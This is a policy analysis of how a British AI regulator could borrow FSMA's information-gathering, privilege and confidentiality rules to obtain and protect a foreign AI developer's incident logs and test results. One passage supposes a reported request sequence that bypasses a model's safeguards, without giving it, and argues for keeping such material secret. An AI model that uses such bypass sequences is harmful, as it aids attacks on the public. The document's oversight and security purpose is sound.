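The regulator could send the notice to the parent instead, but the courts have reached different conclusions about whether British information powers apply to foreign companies. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR Inc, an American engineering company, produce documents it held abroad. KBR Inc had British subsidiaries but did not itself do business in Britain. Judges presume that an Act does not apply to foreign companies abroad unless Parliament intended it to. In January 2024, however, the Court of Appeal held that the CMA could demand documents from BMW and Volkswagen in Germany, because competition law is concerned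 with conduct abroad that affects British markets.

A group rule in an AI statute should therefore state that it covers parent companies abroad if the group sells access to its models in Britain. That would answer the legal objection, but an American court might still decline to enforce a British penalty, and D's parent could ignore the penalty as long as it kept its money out of Britain.

The SEC avoided this difficulty in *Amro* by asking a British regulator to use its own powers in London. To do the same in California, a British AI regulator would need an American body with the legal power to demand safety records and the willingness to use that power for a foreign government. Without one, the British regulator would have to rely on whatever D has in Britain.

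Parliament could strengthen enforcement by borrowing from the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. That Act also lets Ofcom require a company to name a senior manager who can ensure that its answers are complete, and who commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to do so. Under a similar rule, D would have to name somebody with access to the log. If that person lived in California, a British court could do little unless they travelled to Britain, so the statute might require D to give someone in its London office the access and the responsibility.

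The regulator could also ask a court to stop D from selling the new model in Britain until D answered. This would come closest to the threat a bank faces, and it would work even if D's parent had no assets here. It would also hurt customers who wanted the model, and Reynolds already fears that developers will keep their newest models out of Britain. If D still refused, ministers would have to choose between allowing a model whose incident log nobody in government had read and denying it to British banks while their foreign competitors used it.

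## Protecting the recipient and the information

Developer D would be more willing to answer a notice if it knew what it could withhold and who else would see the rest. FSMA lets the recipient of a section 165 notice withhold legal advice and, with large exceptions, confidential information about bank customers. It also makes it a crime for the regulators to pass on most of what they receive. An AI statute should copy that ban, but Parliament wrote it to protect firms, and a leak of D's test results could also harm the public.

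### Legal advice

Section 413 of FSMA, *Protected items*, prevents regulators from using any power in the Act to demand legally privileged material. This includes communications between clients and their legal advisers about legal advice. When someone is suing or expects to be sued, it also includes communications with others, such as expert witnesses, for the purposes of the case. The protection lets people tell their lawyers the truth without creating evidence against themselves. It does not apply to anything held with the intention of furthering a criminal purpose.

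An enclosure is privileged only if it was made in connection with legal advice or a lawsuit, so sending an ordinary document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. In a 2011 judgment published by The National Archives, the High Court considered emails that mixed advice from accountants and solicitors. The judge thought somebody might have believed that attaching the accountants' work to a solicitor's email gave it "the cloak of privilege", but the claimant's own lawyers did not argue that it did.

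D therefore could not hide its hacking results by copying a lawyer into the email. It would have a better argument for withholding a report that its lawyers commissioned for its defence against a customer's lawsuit over an incident. The regulator could not demand that report, but it could still ask D what had happened, because section 413 protects communications and not the underlying facts. If D asked its lawyers to run every incident review, though, the regulator might find few ordinary documents to demand. A legal duty to keep a factual incident log would prevent that.

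### Bank customers' secrets

*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 175* protects information that a bank must keep confidential for its customers. A regulator can demand it only if:

- the bank, or a company in its group, is under investigation;
- the customer, or a company in the customer's group, is under investigation;
- the customer consents;
- the investigating authority has specifically authorised the demand.

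The rule applies to every power in Part XI, including section 165, although its wording assumes an investigation. When the FCA sends a routine notice, it may not be investigating anyone, so it would presumably need the customer's consent or a specific authorisation. The FCA can authorise its own demands, so the rule does not restrict it much, but someone there must at least consider the customer before a demand goes out.

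People's conversations with D's models about their health, marriages and employers are as private as bank records, and D's incident log would quote some of them. An AI statute could require a senior official to approve any notice to hand over conversations that identify users. This would rarely hinder the regulator, because it would normally want to know what the model did, not who was typing.

### Answers as evidence

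Suppose an FCA investigator makes a trader answer questions about a suspected fraud, and prosecutors later charge her with it. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 174* (2000) bars them from using her answers against her unless she raises them first. Without this protection, the threat of punishment for silence would force her to help convict herself. The protection does not apply if she is charged with giving false answers.

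Section 174 covers only statements that appointed investigators compel under sections 171, 172, 173 or 175. A manager who explains a decision in reply to a section 165 notice therefore lacks its protection, although she too had to answer. She would have to persuade the judge that using her answer was unfair, and she would have a reasonable argument. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had denied Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, a fair trial by using answers that government inspectors had compelled him to give. The court distinguished such answers from documents that exist whether or not the suspect cooperates, so D's test reports would have less protection.

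An AI statute should extend the protection in section 174 to answers to notices. D's head of safety might have to sign the description of the new model's safeguards, and she would be more likely to admit a weakness if prosecutors could not use the admission against her at trial. They would lose some evidence, but they could still use the documents and prosecute her for lying.

### Why a willing firm may want a notice

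The accountants in *Amro* said it would help if the FSA compelled them to hand over their clients' papers. Confidentiality contracts commonly make an exception for disclosures required by law, and a court is very unlikely to penalise someone for obeying a valid statutory demand.

An AI developer's incident log might describe failures at the banks that buy its models, and its contracts may forbid it to discuss them unless the law requires it. Some developers might therefore ask an AI regulator to compel them to disclose, so officials have less reason to fear that compulsion would end cooperation.

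But a British notice would not excuse D from American law. In June 2026 the US temporarily imposed export restrictions that essentially barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If the US applied similar restrictions to test results, D's parent would have to disobey either the British or the American government.

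### The ban on disclosure

Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids the regulators to disclose confidential information without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it is about. Information is confidential if it relates to somebody's business or other affairs and the regulator received it while doing its job, whether or not the regulator compelled the firm to provide it. The ban does not cover information that has lawfully become public, or summaries from which nobody could learn anything about a particular person.

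The same ban applies to the regulators' current and former staff, their contractors, the experts who write skilled person reports, and anyone who obtains the information from a regulator, directly or indirectly. It still applies after an unlawful leak, because only lawful publication makes information public for this purpose. Under *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 352* (2000), a person who breaks the ban can go to prison for up to two years. They have a defence if they had no reason to suspect that the information was confidential and took all reasonable care.

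The rule for former staff would suit AI, where researchers move between government and the companies. An official who read D's incident log and then joined a rival would commit a crime by describing it to her new colleagues. But section 348 forbids only disclosure, so she could still use what she had read, for example by avoiding a training method recorded in the log as a failure. Drafters would need to add a ban on using the information.

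#### A forbidden disclosure

The FSA once sent people posing as customers to firms that sold equity release, a way for older homeowners to borrow against their houses. It investigated seven firms further and announced, without naming them, that advisers at all seven had failed to explain a link between the borrowing and later investments. A Mr Lewis asked for the names of the seven firms and of all the firms in the original exercise.

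Allen & Overy's *Financial Services Authority v Information Commissioner* explains why the High Court held that the FSA could not name the seven firms. A list of names may reveal nothing by itself, but anyone who had read the announcement would have learned from this list what those firms' advisers had done wrong. Section 348 did not protect the longer list, because the FSA had chosen the firms on it and had not "received" their names from anyone.

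An AI regulator would find it harder than the FCA to publish anonymous findings, because there are few frontier developers. The FCA could publish the results of its misconduct survey by sector, without naming firms, because it had asked 1,028 of them. If an AI regulator announced that one frontier developer had skipped its biological tests, journalists could easily work out which one.

### Gateways to other bodies

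A complete ban would stop the FCA from giving the police evidence of fraud. Section 349, *Exceptions from section 348* (2017), therefore allows a disclosure that helps somebody carry out a public function, if Treasury regulations permit it. Lawyers call these permissions gateways. The Treasury set them out in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* (2001). As first made, the regulations let the regulator disclose information to:

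- anyone, if this helps the regulator do its own job;
- the Treasury or the Secretary of State, to help them carry out their public functions;
- anyone, for any criminal investigation in Britain or abroad.

The 2001 regulations also list bodies that can receive information for particular functions. By February 2025, their schedules included Ofcom, the Gambling Commission, overseas financial regulators and the National Audit Office, which checks whether public bodies spend money well. Some entries are narrow; the Information Commissioner, for example, can receive material only for work on claims management companies. The regulator can attach conditions to what it passes on, and a recipient who uses the information in breach of them commits an offence.

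Information that a regulator shares through a gateway can become public. Allen & Overy's *Full disclosure* describes a firm that was appealing against a tax assessment when HMRC asked the FCA for confidential information about the firm. The FCA supplied the information without consulting the firm, then allowed HMRC to put it before the tribunal. The tribunal found the information irrelevant and decided in the firm's favour, but mentioned it in the published decision, and the firm suffered "permanent reputational damage". The complaints commissioner for the financial regulators rejected the firm's complaint because the FCA had no duty to consult it.

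When another body asks the FCA for information, the FCA believes it can choose whether to disclose it through a gateway. If that body has the power to compel disclosure, the FCA does not think section 348 would let it refuse.

### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds. Section 44 of that Act exempts information that another law forbids the body to disclose, including information protected by section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. The exemption is absolute, and when the FCA refused a request on this ground in March 2026, it explained that it did not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

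The FCA may even refuse to say whether it holds the requested information. In December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Freedom of Information Act, accepted such a refusal in a case about a named firm's professional liability insurance certificates (ICO, *The Financial Conduct Authority*, 2025).

The FCA argues that secrecy "encourages the free flow of information" because firms would share less if they expected the information to appear in a newspaper. But section 348 does not cover information the regulator creates itself, such as its opinion on whether a firm is following the rules (FCA's *Information we can share*).

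### If D's answers leaked

Suppose D tells the regulator that one sequence of requests gets past the new model's safeguards in a fifth of attempts, and attaches the sequence. If that answer leaked, strangers could use the sequence to get help with a cyberattack or a pathogen until D fixed the flaw, whereas a leak of a bank's committee papers would mostly harm the bank and its customers. Section 348 therefore looks like one of the most useful parts of FSMA to copy. A regulator that could promise secrecy, with prison for officials who broke the promise, would have a good reply to a developer that said its evidence was too dangerous to share.

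But section 348 protects the supplier of the information, so it leaves some dangerous material uncovered. It would not cover the sequence if AISI's own scientists discovered it while testing the model, because the regulator would not have received it from D. The statute should cover anything the regulator or AISI discovers about a model that could help an attacker. D's consent should not be enough for officials to release dangerous material, though D could still publish the sequence, because section 348 binds the regulator and not the supplier.

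A criminal penalty may deter an official from talking to a journalist, but it does not protect the regulator's computers from hackers. A single database of every developer's known weaknesses would attract foreign intelligence services, so it would be safer for the regulator to hold less. It could ask D how often the safeguard failed, and send an inspector to read the sequence at D's office. This would also suit the "reasonably required" test, since the regulator can usually judge a risk without keeping a copy of the instructions for causing it.

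### Other departments and foreign governments

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, according to the government's page on the *AI Security Institute*. If an AI regulator engaged AISI's scientists as its experts, a provision copied from section 348 would bind them. The statute would need a gateway for AISI to use D's answers in its own research, and D might reasonably ask where the information would go next.

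Section 349 lets the Treasury make regulations allowing the financial regulators to give ministers confidential information "for any purpose". An AI law that copied this provision could let ministers read D's files while negotiating a contract with D or deciding whether to subsidise a British rival. An intelligence agency might prefer to exploit a weakness in D's model rather than tell D to fix it. There is no evidence that any department plans to do this, but developers may still be cautious about what they put in writing.

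Sharing information with foreign governments would raise the same worry. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, carried out alongside its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An American developer may not mind its own government seeing the results, but it might mind a gateway that allowed disclosure to every foreign regulator and for every criminal investigation abroad.

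It is unclear how much a promise of secrecy would improve access. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 after giving access to American bodies but not to AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic had not explained why, and British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies. An equivalent of section 348 might have helped if Anthropic feared leaks, but it would have made no difference if the decision reflected American policy.

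The gateways in an AI statute should be narrower than those in FSMA:

| Who wants D's answers | Under a close copy of FSMA's rules | Suggested rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, to study a weakness | Allowed if it advises the regulator, or if regulations list it | Allowed, for assessing risks from AI |
| The government's cyber specialists, to warn hospitals | Allowed if it helps the regulator do its job | Allowed, with only the details a hospital needs |
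| HMRC, for a dispute about D's tax | Allowed, without telling D | Forbidden unless D consents |
| A foreign AI regulator | Allowed if regulations list it | Allowed under a written agreement that limits its use |
| A journalist | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The regulator should also normally tell D before using a gateway, so that D can object or explain which information would be dangerous to pass on. This rule would need an exception for emergencies and for cases where a warning would help a suspect.

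### What Parliament and the public could see

The government already says little about what AISI sees. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

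AISI is still subject to freedom of information law through its parent department. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed AISI, released some of the information requested about an AISI conference (*FOI2024-00412*). Officials who rely on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security have to weigh the public interest. If a provision copied from section 348 covered what developers supplied, officials would no longer have to weigh the public interest before withholding that material, even if a developer's answers showed that the regulator had ignored an obvious danger.

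A person who had reported security problems at a firm complained that the FCA would not reveal what it had done about them, and the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026) accepted that the FCA could keep this confidential. An engineer who warned an AI regulator that D was hiding a test result might likewise never learn whether anybody had looked into it. Secrecy can also restrict the people who check the regulator. The Commissioner's *BSPS group complaint update* (2025) explains that she had asked the FCA for its views before disclosing material it had left out of its own report, because section 348 might cover some of it.

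Parliament can get round the ban. In 2018 the Commons Treasury Committee obtained an expert report on how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses, and published it in full after the FCA had published only a summary. That was awkward for RBS, but publishing D's biological-weapon results in full could be dangerous.

MPs are already dissatisfied with their access to AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. A secrecy law would give officials another reason to put MPs off unless it also specified what they must tell Parliament.

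The statute could let a small group of MPs and peers read D's answers in private, as the Intelligence and Security Committee does with secret material about the intelligence agencies. It could also give the National Audit Office a gateway for checking how well the regulator did its job, as the office has for the FCA.

The public would also need some information, so the regulator could publish its conclusion about each major release and say whether it relied on evidence it had withheld. METR was free to disclose this about its review of Anthropic. Readers would still have to take the regulator's word for what the evidence contained, but they would know whether the regulator had examined D's model before the release and whether it had been satisfied.
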